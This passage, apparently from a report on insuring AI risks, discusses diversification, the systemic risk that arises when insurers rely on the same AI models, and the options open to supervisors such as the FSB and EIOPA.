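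Wagner concludes that full diversification is no longer desirable when crises bring such extra costs, and that the best amount of diversification may be arbitrarily low. Beale and colleagues (2011) describe the same tension from the regulator's side in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. If the regulator cares most about avoiding several failures at once, the assets each bank would choose to hold are not the ones that best protect the system.

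The Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, has applied similar reasoning to AI. Blier-Wong reports that in 2024 the board identified dependence on outside providers and correlated responses as channels of financial risk. Insurers that use the same models in their own work could raise reserves or withdraw cover at the same time. But Blier-Wong also notes that when a provider repairs a fault in a shared model, every insurer that adopts the new version benefits.

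EIOPA thinks the variety of insurers' capital models helps to limit herding. A single correlation matrix for AI risks would be easier to supervise, but it would encourage every insurer to seek the same mix of developers. A supervisor could instead collect data from all insurers, which no single insurer can do, and allow less credit for AI models that many of them already depend on. But some insurers would then steer customers towards less popular models, which fewer people have tested and which may be less reliable.
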